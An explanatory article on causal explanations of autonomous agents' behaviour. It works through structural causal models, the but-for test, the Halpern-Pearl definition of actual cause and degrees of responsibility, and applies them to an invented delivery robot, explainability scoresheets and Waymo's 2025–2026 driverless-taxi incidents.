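# Causal explanations of autonomous agents' behaviour and what makes them usable

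## What is a causal explanation of an agent's behaviour?

A causal explanation of an agent's behaviour answers why the agent did something by identifying what brought the behaviour about. Philosophers have long studied such explanations as part of their work on causation. Computer scientists took up the subject because driverless cars, robots, planning programs and language models that use software tools now act with little step-by-step direction, and someone has to account for what they do.

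*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of "agent". The broadest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition adds that an autonomous agent acts over time and in pursuit of its own agenda. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress goal-directed action with limited external control, and do not require anything like a human mind. For explanation, it is enough that an agent chooses its own actions over time in pursuit of a task. The agent usually also has an overseer, a person such as an operator, engineer or accident investigator who can correct, stop, repair or judge it.

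Overseers and the public ask why autonomous agents behave as they do. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported mounting questions about why Waymo's driverless taxis had stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a chain of causes. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation before proceeding. On the Saturday of the outage they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then began refining the confirmation rules and giving its cars more information about regional outages.

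*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026) reports a smaller case, in which several robots belonging to the company Coco bunched up on a pavement. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made them all reroute at once as they left their station, and said it had since fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards. Both accounts come from companies describing their own failures, so they deserve some caution. Still, in each case the event that set off the trouble (a power cut, a deployment error) is not quite what the company later changed.

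### Why this rather than that?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Every why-question presupposes the fact to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. "Why did the robot stop?", for example, presupposes that the robot stopped. Choosing the explanandum takes some care, because the facts that the robot stopped, that it stopped just short of the door and that it stood still for ten minutes may well have different causes.

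"Why" is also ambiguous. Miller borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett a distinction between "how come?", which asks for the process that led to something, and "what for?", which asks for its purpose. If an overseer asks why a robot stopped, "so as not to hit anybody" gives the purpose of its stopping rule. That may be true of the design even if the robot stopped for some other reason on a particular occasion. A causal explanation has to identify what made the robot stop on that occasion.

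Most of the scholars Miller reviews hold that why-questions have the contrastive form "why this rather than that?", even when the speaker leaves out the second half. The thing that happened is the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind is the foil. Miller's example is the question why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

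An overseer may contrast a robot's stopping with different foils. The question may be why it stopped rather than taking the other corridor, why it stopped while another robot of the same make went through, or why it stopped today when it passed yesterday. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller reports, call these contrasts within one object, between objects and between times, respectively. Contrary to the majority view, they argue that some why-questions are about plain facts and have no hidden foil. People typically ask these out of curiosity, and a good answer traces an unbroken causal chain. Contrastive questions tend to come up when something unexpected has happened, which is the usual situation of an overseer.

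A foil makes behaviour easier to explain, because the answer needs to include only what differs between the two cases. Without one, the list of relevant factors grows quickly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes a coffee-fetching agent programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. If someone asks why the agent went to get its own card, without giving a foil, the answer contains six factors for a task of three actions. People seldom want that much detail and normally pick out one or two causes.

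### Tendencies, single events and runs of behaviour

General causation, also called type causation, concerns tendencies, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer or whether closed doors tend to stop robots. Actual causation concerns single events, such as what stopped this robot today, and it calls for different methods. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a car accident caused by faulty brakes and not by the pouring rain. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, describe general causation as forward-looking, since it serves prediction and rests on statistics from past cases, and actual causation as backward-looking. They favour actual causation for explaining failures of machines such as self-driving cars, because the failures that most need explaining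 can be rare. A tendency also doesn't establish what caused a particular event, since closed doors might stop robots nine times in ten and still have had nothing to do with today's halt.

Explaining what an agent did also differs from explaining a model's output. Much work on explainable AI concerns a fixed mapping from an input to an output. For example, a classifier labels an image, and the explanation ranks the parts of the image by their influence on the label. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an agent's trajectory, a sequence of internal states, actions and observations that succeeds or fails as a whole. Each action changes what the agent observes next. A driverless car that swerves round one obstacle meets the next from a new angle, so an early event can matter a great deal to a later crash. If that event isn't visible in the input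 at the moment of the crash, a ranking of the parts of that input would miss it.

### A delivery robot halts

To reason about such cases exactly, researchers write down a structural causal model: a set of variables, with equations stating how each one depends on others. A small invented example is enough to show how it works. A delivery robot is driving along a corridor and halts. Five variables describe the situation, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

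- P: a person is in the robot's path.
- D: a door ahead is closed.
- G: the person guard, a safety routine, fires.
- R: the door rule, a second routine, fires.
- H: the robot halts.

Three equations connect them:

- G = P. The guard fires if there is a person.
- R = D and not G. The door rule fires if the door is closed and the guard is silent.
- H = G or R. The robot halts if either routine fires.

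The values of P and D come from the corridor, not from the model's equations. An assignment of values to such outside factors is called a context. (In Halpern's notation, P and D would each copy an outside variable, but the arithmetic is the same.) If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context and the equations together determine the values of all the other variables.

Today there is a person in the path and the door is closed, so P = 1 and D = 1. The guard fires: G = 1. The door rule needs a silent guard and does not get one, so R = 0. The robot halts, since H = 1 or 0 = 1. The other three contexts work out in the same way:

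| Person (P) | Door closed (D) | Guard fires (G) | Door rule fires (R) | Robot halts (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (today) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each of these equations, the variables on the right determine the value of the variable on the left, but not the reverse. For example, if an engineer presses the emergency stop, H becomes 1, but this does not make a person appear in the corridor.

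Pressing the emergency stop is an intervention because it forces a variable to take a chosen value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents an intervention by replacing the equation that normally determines the variable with the chosen value, leaving every other equation unchanged, and solving again. For example, if an engineer disables the door rule, R = 0 replaces the second equation, whatever the door is doing. The other two equations stay the same, and the robot now halts exactly when the guard fires.

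### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association ("seeing"), intervention ("doing") and counterfactuals ("imagining"). "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" is a question about association. "Will my headache go if I take aspirin?" is about intervention, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about counterfactuals.

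The robot example shows how much the levels can differ. Suppose that over many runs a person is in the path half the time and, independently, the door is closed half the time. The four rows of the table are then equally common, and the robot halts in three out of four runs.

At the level of observation, an overseer picks out the logged runs in which the door rule did not fire. These are the first, second and fourth rows, and the robot halted in two of the three. If the engineer instead intervenes and disables the door rule in every run, the robot halts only when there is a person, which is half the time. The two rates differ because the runs in which the rule does not fire are often those in which the guard has fired and halted the robot. The two-thirds rate from the logs is therefore a wrong forecast of what disabling the rule would do, and more logs of the same kind would not correct it.

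A counterfactual question concerns one run that has already happened. Suppose the robot halted today with a person present and the door closed. Would it have halted if the person had not been there? An experiment that kept people out of the corridor would lower the average halting rate from three-quarters to one-half, which shows that people make this robot more likely to halt. But that average doesn't answer the question about today, when the door was closed. If we keep the door closed and set P to 0, the guard does not trigger but the door rule does, so the robot would certainly still have halted.

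Pearl claims that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) formalises this claim. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) summarises the theorem as saying that two models that agree on everything at a lower level need not, in general, agree at a higher one. Miller matches the levels to kinds of question and puts "why?" at the top, as the most demanding. A review of causal methods in robotics, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), also reports the view that "why?" is harder for a robot to answer than "what are you going to do?" or "how?", partly because the reply must suit the intentions of the person asking.

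The difficulty is small in the corridor example because the overseer can see the door, but real contexts include much that nobody recorded. In Pearl's example of a drug trial, no one can find out how the patients who received the drug would have fared without it. Such comparisons are easier to make with a simulated agent. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car whose surroundings are the only source of variation, so an engineer can rerun exactly the same scene with one obstacle removed. How well the results apply to a physical vehicle depends on how good the simulator is.

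### The but-for test

The but-for test is the oldest way to use counterfactuals to identify causes. A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to a remark by David Hume in 1748 and its modern form to the philosopher David Lewis in 1973. Courts also use the test. It is simple to run on a causal model by keeping the context fixed, changing the suspected factor, and checking whether the outcome changes.

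If P = 0 and D stays at 1, then G = 0, R = 1 and H = 1. The robot still halts without the person, because the door rule stops it, so the person is not a but-for cause of the halt. If instead D = 0 and P = 1, the guard fires as before and again H = 1. The door is therefore not a but-for cause either, even though the person or the door alone would have been enough to stop the robot.

Philosophers call this pattern preemption, in which one factor produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it otherwise. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) writes the example as equations, which are the same as the robot's except for the names: the bottle shatters if either rock hits it, Suzy's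 rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers has not hit. By the but-for test, neither throw caused the bottle to shatter. Halpern considers it obvious that Suzy's throw should still count as a cause, and most writers on the subject think the case reveals a defect in the test.

The test also fails under overdetermination, where two factors are each enough to produce the outcome and both take effect. Elimelech and colleagues mention two arsonists who drop lit matches in the same forest when one match would have been enough. The robot's behaviour would be overdetermined if its door rule ignored the guard, because both routines would then fire together.

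A defender of the test could describe the outcome more precisely and ask why *the guard* halted the robot. The person then passes the test, because with P = 0 the guard does not halt the robot. Researchers do sharpen outcomes in this way. Yaacov and colleagues, for example, count a simulated crash as the same failure only if the car hits the same obstacle. But whoever asks the sharper question must already know that the guard halted the robot, which is a large part of what the overseer wanted to find out. The sharper question is also not the one an operator with a parcel to deliver needs answered, because it makes no difference to the operator which routine is holding the robot still.

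That operator must choose what to do, for example ask the person to step aside or open the door. Yaacov and colleagues argue that an engineer who knows how to reproduce a failure does not necessarily know how to avoid it, and vice versa. What caused the halt in the corridor and what the operator should do about it are therefore separate questions.

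## What makes an explanation adequate, and for whom?

An explanation that suits the operator in the corridor may be of little use to the engineer who maintains the robot and wants to know which routine fired. Whether an explanation is adequate therefore depends on what it explains, who receives it, what they want it for, and when it arrives.

Software engineers can write such a relation into the requirements for a system. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) describe such a requirement as specifying what needs explaining, how, when and to whom. They took inspiration from earlier taxonomies, including Köhl and colleagues' *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019). A non-functional requirement concerns how well a system does its job, such as how quickly or securely, rather than what the job is.

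In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) put purpose first. They argue that before assessing a system, one has to identify its stakeholders, their goals and how much risk is acceptable. For example, an elderly person who depends on a household robot needs to know less about how it works than an agency that certifies such robots for sale.

### Five criteria

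Even when the recipient, purpose and moment are fixed, an explanation of the robot's halt can fail in several ways:

- It can be untrue of the system. If the display blames a low battery and the battery played no part, the explanation is not faithful. Winikoff and colleagues call this criterion veracity, and think invented reasons can be worse than none because they mislead.
- It can be irrelevant to the question. "There was a person in the path" explains why the robot halted rather than driving on, but not why it halted rather than taking the other corridor.
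- It can be unintelligible. A log entry reading "G = 1, R = 0" means nothing to a passer-by.
- It can come too late. An engineer's correct analysis on Friday does not help an operator with a parcel to deliver on Monday.
- It can leave the recipient with nothing to do.

Researchers define the last criterion, actionability, in different ways. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) defines an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. That definition comes from work on recourse, meaning what someone can do about an unwelcome automated decision. It also applies fairly easily to an overseer who wants an agent to behave differently. Sander Beckers has formally defined which explanations can guide action in this way.

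The criteria can conflict. Suppose the robot's display has room for one short line, and there is a person in the path and a closed door ahead. "Person in path" is true, but if the operator asks the person to step aside, the door will still keep the robot halted. "Clear the path and open the door" would get the robot moving, but it doesn't show which routine halted it, so an engineer who reads it later might waste time on a door rule that never fired. A longer message could serve both people but would take longer to read, which matters little in a corridor but more in a car at speed.

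### The scoresheet, applied to the delivery robot

Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet as a short form for comparing how explainable different systems are. It separates global explanations of how a system works in general from local explanations of a particular run.

To see how the form works, suppose that the delivery robot's maker publishes its three rules and that the robot logs all five variables. Suppose also that an engineer at the company answers questions by hand. The completed sheet would look roughly like this:

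| Part of the sheet | Items | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Source code; training data; access to developers; access to trusted domain experts | Code available; training data not applicable; a developer is available; no outside expert |
| Veracity | Reliability of explanations (low, high or not applicable) and the steps that ensure it | High, because answers come from the log |
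| Global explanations | How the system works; how well it works | How: yes. How well: no, since there are no figures on how often the guard misses a person |
| Features of local explanations | Customised to the individual; interactive; indication of confidence; indication of scope | The engineer can tailor answers, take follow-up questions and say how far an answer generalises; the log holds no confidence levels |
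| Concepts used | Examples, features, beliefs, events or percepts, goals, actions, preferences, values, other | Events (a person detected) and actions (halting) |
| Questions about the past | Did? Why? Why not? Contrastive | All four |
| Questions about the future | Will? Why? Why not? Contrastive | None, since the robot records no plans |
| Hypothetical questions | What if? How to be? How to still be? | All three, by solving the equations again |
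| Generation of answers | Fully automated, partly automated or manual | Manual |

An operator who asks the hypothetical question "How to be?" wants to know which changes would produce a chosen outcome. For the robot to be moving, for example, the path must be clear and the door must be open. An operator who asks "How to still be?" wants to know which changes would leave the outcome as it is, such as opening the door while the person stays where they are. Operators most need answers to these two questions, and the "why?" box does not cover them.

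A supplementary checklist breaks down the two global items. An adequate account of how a system works describes its structure and process. An adequate account of how well it works covers its performance, risks (including ethical ones) and limitations, such as situations where it should not be used. For systems that learn from data, the checklist adds the source and size of the data and how the developers selected and cleaned it.

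Veracity is the hardest item to fill in. Winikoff and colleagues regard an explanation as reliable if it comes directly from the module that made the decision or from that module's log. Some systems instead use a second, simpler model to produce explanations, and someone then has to check that this model agrees with the one that made the decision. One test is to look for two scenarios in which the system behaves differently even though its explanation for the first mentions only features that both share. If a robot halts in one run "because the corridor is narrow" but drives through an equally narrow corridor in the next, the width cannot be the whole reason it halted.

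When Winikoff and colleagues filled in the sheet for six real systems, the number of ticked boxes was a poor guide to quality. ChatGPT, recommending activities for a city visit, surprised them by answering many types of question. But they found no information on any steps to make its answers match its actual reasons, so they concluded that nobody could rely on those answers. A service robot that plans how to fetch coffee kept a trustworthy log of what it did and why, but its developers had to extract each answer by hand. Simulated search-and-rescue drones did well on both counts, answering automatically from execution logs. In a taxi system that combined planning with learning, the planner's log could support reliable explanations, but the module that carried out low-level actions offered none.

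Only the scoresheet's authors have used it so far. It has no item for how quickly a system answers, which matters for moving machines. It records which questions a system can answer, but finding out whether the answers help anyone requires experiments with people.

### Tracing a decision back to a written requirement

A faithful explanation ties behaviour to the program that produced it, but the program may not do what its owners asked for. The same three researchers address this in a companion paper. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025), in *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, link each decision to the written requirement behind it, in five steps:

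1. Domain experts and developers write the requirements together as short structured stories.
2. A developer picks a story to implement.
3. The developer builds the agent so that every decision leaves a record of what triggered it, which beliefs the agent consulted, which criteria it applied and what it then did.
4. The running agent sends these records to a central store. Each one carries the identifier of the requirement that supplied the criteria.
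5. Developers and domain experts query the store, while a monitoring program continuously checks behaviour against the requirements.

The example is again an agent that fetches coffee. The requirement lists three plans and a condition for each: the kitchen if a staff card is available, a colleague's office if Ann is in, and the shop if there is money. When someone asks why the agent chose the kitchen, the software retrieves the record of that decision, looks up the requirement and confirms that the decision complied. It then answers that the agent believed it had a staff card and no money and that Ann was out, and that it applied the criteria in the requirement.

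That is a good answer because only one plan was available. If the agent had also had money, the staff card would explain why the kitchen was possible, but not why the agent preferred it to the shop. To answer that contrastive question, the record would also have to refer to a rule for ranking the plans.

The link to requirements helps an overseer distinguish two faults that look alike from outside. If an agent breaks a sound requirement, a developer should repair the program. If it correctly follows a bad requirement, the people who wrote the requirement need to reconsider it. Rodriguez and colleagues planted errors in the coffee agent and report that the system detected "a range" of them. Their three-page paper gives no counts, so the test shows that the idea can work but not how often.

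### Learning why without learning too much

Using logs to explain everything to everyone also creates a privacy problem, because the reason for one person's outcome may be private information about someone else. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that their pay demand exceeded a threshold. If the applicant then sees a similar candidate succeed, they can infer something about that candidate's salary.

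Finkbeiner and colleagues deal with both sides of the problem in one logical language. Its participants are all those who act and observe, whether human or machine. The basic explainability requirement is:

□ ( ψ → ∃X K<sub>a</sub> ( X ⇝ ψ ) )

Here ψ is the outcome to be explained, the box means "at every moment", ∃X means "there is some X", the wavy arrow means "is the cause of", and K<sub>a</sub> means "participant *a* knows that". The formula means that whenever the outcome occurs, there is something the participant knows to be its cause. In the basic version, the cause may involve only the participant's own actions.

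In this logic, a participant knows something if it holds in every possible run of the system that would have looked the same to them so far. An operator who sees only that the corridor robot has halted cannot tell whether the context contains a person, a closed door or both. Since the cause is not the same in all three contexts, the operator does not know it.

The main example in the paper is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step and the first bidder wins. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at step two and wins, while Bidder 1 bids at step three. Bidder 1 lost because it did not bid at either of the first two steps. A bid at step two would have tied, and might have won. If bidders see only their own bids and results and the auctioneer's moves, Bidder 1 cannot distinguish this run from one in which Bidder 2 bid at step one. In that run, only a bid at step one could have helped Bidder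 1. The loss has a different cause in each run, so Bidder 1 cannot know which cause applies.

Publishing all the bids solves this but exposes everyone's behaviour. Finkbeiner and colleagues tried a third design, in which the system announces that a first bid has arrived without revealing who made it. The privacy requirement, written in the same language, is that Bidder 1 must never know that Bidder 2 is bidding at a given moment. Their program checked the three designs against both kinds of requirement.

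| Auction design | Loser can learn which of their own actions caused the loss | Loser can learn how others' bids caused it | Bids stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | Yes |
| All bids public | Yes | Yes | No |
| First bid announced anonymously | Yes | No | Yes, with three or more bidders |

With only two bidders, the anonymous announcement reveals who made the first bid, because the bidder who did not make it knows that the other did. Such cases are easy to overlook on paper, which is a good reason to use a checker to find them.

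The paper illustrates a similar point with games. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, players who lose know what they should have played. Some people add a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then doesn't know whether the opponent chose paper or the well, so they can't tell whether scissors or paper would have won. The checker correctly reports that this version fails the basic requirement.

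The program examines all possible runs of a model, not the behaviour of a finished product. With five bidders, each explainability check took about 7 to 10 seconds. The largest models had several thousand states, far fewer than the software of a driverless car would need. The logic also assumes that participants remember everything they have seen and draw every inference from it. Passing the check therefore shows that the necessary information reaches someone in time, but not that a tired operator would understand it.

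### What people do with explanations

Researchers have only recently begun to list the actions that explanations are supposed to support. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) reviewed the survey literature, sorted the contents of explanations into ten categories of information, and noted what a user could do in response to each. Some responses are mental, such as trusting a system more or deciding to keep using it. Others involve interacting with the system, such as requesting more information, or acting outside it, such as asking another person for help.

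The literature offered many ways to change one's mind but only seven distinct interactions and six outside actions. Nearly every survey covered explanations of individual decisions and of how the model operates, but at most two mentioned what the model's makers had assumed about its use or who was responsible for it, which an overseer needs to know to get an agent fixed.

Three years later, for *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using a system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers one that places pupils in computing courses. Participants talked through what they would do with a mock screen. From 737 quotations, the researchers identified 12 categories of information and 60 actions, including calling a pharmacist and messaging a colleague. The 60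 are not quite comparable with the earlier 13 practical actions, because they also include changes of belief, but the increase suggests that designers had been thinking about a narrow range of uses.

One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables the model used, replied, "I think I would trust the application more." Mansi and colleagues count this as an action. The 2024 definition would not, because trusting a recommendation does not change the recommendation. This narrower definition seems better suited to oversight, where greater trust without better grounds can do harm. The interviews also concerned advice that a professional could ignore, whereas the overseer of a moving vehicle has fewer options and much less time. They recorded what people expected to do, not what they did.

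### Waymo's freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

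Waymo had already explained similar incidents that spring. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the cars had entered closed zones either because they failed to detect closure signs or because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards (Quartz, 2026). Waymo promised better software and new operating procedures, and freeway rides returned gradually from late July. But a DMV spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the cars had continued to drive into construction zones after those corrective actions.

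The "either ... or" in the June explanation describes how such incidents tend to come about, but leaves open which cause was at work in any one of them. The two causes call for different repairs. A car that fails to detect a sign needs better perception, while one that detects the sign and drives on needs different priorities. The explanation could still be true even though the problem returned in November, since the repairs may have been too weak or the new incidents may have had another cause.

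Someone being driven past traffic cones needs to know what the car is about to do and how to get help. A passenger in one of the three cars on Route 101 would have had little use for this analysis at the time. The more general information is useful earlier, when people decide whether to take a driverless car on the freeway. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that companies should be more open about the technology's limits, so that people know how far to trust it.

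Waymo also has remote staff who can step in when a car gets into difficulty. It is most useful for them to know how the car currently represents the lane ahead. If the car has missed the closure, sending it a message that the lane is closed might be enough. If it has detected the closure and rated another hazard as worse, that message adds nothing, and the staff have to deal with the other hazard or stop the car.

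Engineers need to make the same distinction for every recorded incident, but they can take days over it. They also need to know, for each recording, whether the new software would have kept the car out. They can't tell this from the log alone, so someone has to rerun the scene.

The regulator needs more than a correct account of the past. KQED reports that the restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, which depends on how the cars will behave in future. By Waymo's own figures, as Sataua gives them, its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. On the scoresheet this would count as information on how well the system works. It is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road, but it does not explain why three of them drove into a closure. Reimer also warns that the software has changed since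 the cars drove many of those miles.

Official recall reports do not always give a causal explanation. NHTSA's recall form has a field headed "Description of the Cause", but in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which covers a Waymo recall over collisions with gates and chains, that field contains only the letters "NR". Later, in November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

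The November incidents injured nobody, but if a car had struck a road worker, a court would have needed to know what caused that particular collision. It might also have asked what the company had learned from the incidents in the spring. Evidence for such a case has to survive cross-examination by an opposing expert, so accuracy matters more than speed or simplicity.

These roles overlap in practice. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took on different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. The scoresheet therefore does not group its items by stakeholder type.

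### Standards and legal duties

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that the engineering body IEEE published in 2022, does sort its requirements that way. As Winikoff and colleagues summarise it, the standard distinguishes end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale of transparency. For end users the levels are:

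- 0: no transparency.
- 1: general information on how the system works.
- 2: the same information in interactive form.
- 3: answers to "why?" questions about specific cases.
- 4: answers to "what if?" questions.
- 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

For accident investigators, the standard requires an event data recorder, like an aircraft's black box. Winikoff and colleagues object that the standard gives little detail on explanations themselves. Its worked example is a medical diagnosis system that clinicians must be able to ask "why?" and "what if?". The assessment does not cover whether the answers match the system's actual reasons.

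The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems. It also requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

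These rights suit a person refused a loan better than a road worker who meets a driverless taxi in a closed lane. The Act also leaves motor vehicles largely to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

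## When does something count as the actual cause of what an agent did?

Under the but-for test, the delivery robot's halt has no cause, because the door would have stopped the robot if the person had not. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed the best-known fix in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015 to make it simpler and stricter. The 2015 version applies the but-for test while holding some of the other facts as they actually were.

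### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The definition applies to a particular causal model in a particular context. The suspected cause, written X = x, is a variable with its actual value, or several variables with theirs. It is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if those variables keep their actual values and X takes some different value, φ does not occur.
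3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2 by itself.

Halpern writes condition 2 as:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

Here M is the model, u is the context, x′ is the changed value of the suspected cause, and w stands for the actual values of the variables in W. The arrows represent interventions, ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context. Together, W, w and x′ form the witness, the evidence that X = x made a difference.

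If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test, so a single but-for cause is always an actual cause. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

In the corridor, there is a person in the path (P = 1) and the door is closed (D = 1). The guard has fired (G = 1), the door rule has not (R = 0), and the robot has halted (H = 1). An overseer can test each suspect by solving the equations again:

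| Suspect | Change | Variables kept at their actual values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | P = 0 | None | The door rule fires and the robot still halts |
| Person | P = 0 | R = 0 | Neither routine fires and the robot drives on |
| Closed door | D = 0 | Any of P, G and R, or none | The guard fires and the robot still halts |

The person is therefore a cause of the halt, and the silent door rule is part of the witness. If an engineer had disabled the door rule and nobody had been in the path, the robot would have kept going.

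The closed door is not a cause. It could make a difference only if the guard had not fired, but the guard did fire, so the definition does not allow holding G at 0. The door also cannot be part of a joint cause with the person, because the person alone meets condition 2. The guard's firing passes the same test as the person, so the halt has at least two causes, one of which led to the other. The definition does not determine which to mention.

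Halpern uses only actual values because people do the same when they argue about causes. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, they point out that her rock hit it and his didn't. An overseer could similarly point out that the guard fired and the door rule didn't.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow other variables to take values they did not have, such as Billy not throwing. Allowing this alone would make Billy's throw a cause too, so both versions require that X = x still be enough for the outcome under the imagined changes.

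The 2001 version nevertheless gives the wrong answer in a case where a prisoner can die in two ways. B may fire a gun that A has loaded, or C may load and fire a gun alone. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version avoids this by strengthening the extra condition. The 2015 version avoids it without an extra condition, because B did not actually shoot. Halpern also proved that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both older versions, so the 2015 version is the strictest.

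### Overdetermination and degrees of responsibility

Suppose the maker replaces the robot's two routines with a single rule, under which the robot halts if there is a person or a closed door (H = P or D). If both are present, the robot would still halt if only the person were removed or only the door were opened, but not if both changes were made. The cause is therefore the pair, and the person and the door are each part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this definition.

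If the robot instead halted only when both were present (H = P and D), each would be a but-for cause. In the older versions, the person and the door each count as a cause under either rule, whereas the 2015 version distinguishes the two rules. The difference matters to an operator, who has to deal with both obstacles under the "or" rule but only one under the "and" rule.

Causation in this sense is all or nothing, but people often want to know how much a factor mattered. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome as:

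1 / (k + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner has responsibility 1, since changing any one of them changes the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any single vote matters, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. The degrees need not add up to 1, as the 6–5 election shows.

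Under the "or" rule, the door would have to be open before the person made a difference. This is one change, so the person has responsibility 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does the door. (Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the 2001 definition, which counts each of them as a cause.)

The original robot is less straightforward. If we hold the door rule as it actually was, not firing, the halt already depends on the person, so k = 0 and the person has responsibility 1. But this involves imagining a closed door, an empty path and a door rule that fails to fire. Chockler and Halpern concede that the matching situation in the bottle story, where the perfectly accurate Billy throws and misses, may be unreasonable. If we exclude such situations, the halt depends on the person only if we first open the door, so the person's responsibility falls to 1/2.

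Engineers can use the measure to check for single points of failure. If a component has responsibility 1 for a safety stop, its failure alone would prevent the stop. If three components each have responsibility 1/3, the system can lose any two and still work. Some evidence also suggests that the measure matches human judgement. Miller describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the responsibility of individuals in a group playing a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted their judgements better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the true number.

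Calculating responsibility requires knowing all the facts. For when they are not all known, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average responsibility across the situations someone considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability. Suppose someone is about to step into the path of the "or" robot before it arrives, and thinks the door is equally likely to be open or closed. Their responsibility for the halt will be 1 if the door is open and 1/2 if it is closed, so their degree of blame is 3/4.

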